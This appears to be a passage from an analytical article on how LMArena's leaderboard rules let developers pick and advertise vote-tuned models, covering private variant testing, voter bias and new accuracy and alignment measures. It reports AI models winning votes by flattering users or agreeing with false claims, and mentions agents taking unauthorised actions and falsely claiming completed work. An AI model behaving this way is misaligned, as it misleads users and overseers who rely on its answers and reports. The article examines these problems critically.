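The two-week rule loosened the policy. In 2024, a model had to be public before Arena would rank it. Now a developer can get a preliminary score for an unreleased model if it offers the model for direct chat on Arena, publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks of the score, and confirms that the released model will be identical. The conditions are sensible, but they let a company advertise a ranking before independent users can try the model outside Arena.

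These rules would have caught the experimental Maverick. Meta couldn't honestly have confirmed that it was identical to the released version, and if Meta had falsely confirmed it, Arena would have removed the score. Arena removes a score only until it can test the right model, and a company that broke the rule would already have had a few days of good publicity before the removal.

A less obvious difference would be harder to catch. In 2025 Meta disclosed the difference in its small print, and it had released the ordinary version's weights for anyone to run. A developer that serves a model only through its own website or API reveals neither the difference nor the weights. The policy requires removal "if it is determined" that the versions differ, but it gives no method for determining this. Arena could send the same few thousand prompts to both versions and compare the length, formatting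 and tone of the answers.

The identity clause also covers only models that Arena ranks before release. For models that are already public, the policy requires 30 days of access but doesn't require the model to stay the same during that time. OpenAI's April 2025 update changed GPT-4o's behaviour a great deal under the same name. The mid-2025 policy required models to "remain static" while listed, but this rule applied only to services that companies built on other developers' models, and Arena no longer ranks those services.

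Arena's October policy also quietly drops a permission that let the developer of a public model choose its system prompt on Arena. The permission was in place until at least April 2026, and a company could have used it to make the ranked model chattier without changing its weights.

In mid-2025 Arena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July, so that anyone could reproduce it. In its 2026 policies, Arena promises only a fraction of the data but still says that anyone can audit the rankings. It released the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026, but that history includes only the models it chose to rank.

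### What a developer may still do

A developer can still test several private variants on Arena at once, see their results privately, withdraw any of them and release the one that scores best. Arena's policy requires at least one public model in every battle and reserves at least 20% of battles for public models alone, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model. Arena also gives developers conversation data from the tests to help them improve their models.

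The new rules mostly ensure that the ranked model and the released model are the same. A developer can follow them and still choose its release entirely by votes. In April 2025, Meta used an emoticon-heavy version on Arena and released a plainer one to everyone else. A company that wants the same high rank today has to release the version voters liked, so the rules may bring more vote-tuned models to the public. The rules make the rankings more accurate, but they also give Arena voters more influence over the models other people use.

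In a June 2025 post, LMArena wrote that if testing and data help models to "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing!" It argued that voters are unpaid, ask about things they care about and know their own needs better than a researcher who writes test questions. It added that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so no developer can memorise the test.

The argument is strong when people can judge the answers they get. Someone who asks for a shorter email can tell which of two versions is better, and a programmer can run both pieces of code. On such tasks, the best-liked of ten variants is probably the most useful. The argument is weak when people ask whether they were right in a quarrel, because experiments and Arena's own votes show that people tend to favour the answer that takes their side.

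Arena's voters don't represent the general public. Singh and colleagues note that they lean towards software developers. A published sample of 33,000 Arena conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. According to The Decoder, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy grew suspicious of the rankings when a Gemini model that had disappointed him ranked far ahead of the rest, while Claude 3.5, which he found among the best for daily use, ranked much lower. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a high average among Arena's users may be a poor guide to how well a model suits other people.

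### Changes to what Arena measures

In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that adjusts preference scores for factual accuracy. This comes closer to changing the selection criterion than any of the eligibility rules do, because it changes the order of the models. A model that wins votes by agreeing with a false claim should rank lower on this leaderboard, but one that wins them by calling a dull poem brilliant might not, since the praise contains no fact to check.

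In October Arena added the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they worked as agents. It measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of completed work, but not flattery. BullshitBench, an earlier test that Arena described in March, is closer to a measure of flattery because it tests whether a model challenges a nonsensical premise or goes along with it. Across more than 80 models, the share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. Because that range is so wide, adjusting for this behaviour could reorder the main leaderboard considerably, but Arena presented the results separately.

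Developers can choose which ranking to pursue and advertise, so these additions will change their behaviour only if customers pay attention to them. Arena is also making it easier for developers to select models that will win votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that AutoEvals launched in July 2026. They rank models using reward models, which are built from millions of users' preferences and predict which answer people would choose. If a developer can use such a reward model on unreleased candidates, it can pick the likely favourite out of hundreds without any private battles, so even a strict cap on private variants would make little difference.

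Arena has a financial reason to keep AI developers happy. In 2024, gifts funded it entirely. It began selling evaluation services in September 2025, with AI developers among the intended customers, and by June 2026 it was earning at a rate of $100 million a year. This doesn't show that money influenced Arena's rules, most of which became stricter over the same period. But Arena most clearly rejected the two recommendations that its customers would probably like least, which were to publish every score and to cap private tests.

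### Private testing and Meta since 2025

There seems to be no public count of private variants after March 2025, when Singh and colleagues stopped collecting data. Arena's last total is from April 2025, by which time it had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and ranked about 400 public ones. Arena still lets developers test as many variants as it can handle, so private testing has probably continued, but outsiders can't tell how many variants a developer tested to get a given score.

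According to the changelog, Arena added five successive versions of a model that Amazon labelled "experimental chat" to its main leaderboard between October 2025 and March 2026. The label resembles the one on Meta's Maverick, but Amazon's practice may be much better because its versions have separate dated names and scores, so readers can see at least five of its attempts. The changelog has no explanation of how each version met the requirement to be public.

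Meta returned to the text leaderboard in April 2026 with Muse Spark, a new model, and Arena later added versions 1.1 and 1.3. These entries have ordinary version numbers, with no sign of a special edition for Arena. This is consistent with the new rules, but it isn't evidence that Meta tests fewer variants or chooses among them differently. Meta doesn't appear to have announced any change to how it selects a model for release.

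Arena could make such scores easier to interpret by showing the number of private variants next to each one, without having to reveal the losing scores. Singh and colleagues also asked developers to disclose this number. If a new model had a preliminary score based on 1,000 votes and the number 27 beside it, readers would know that roughly 22 points of its score could be luck and that the developer had given Arena's voters 27 models to choose from.
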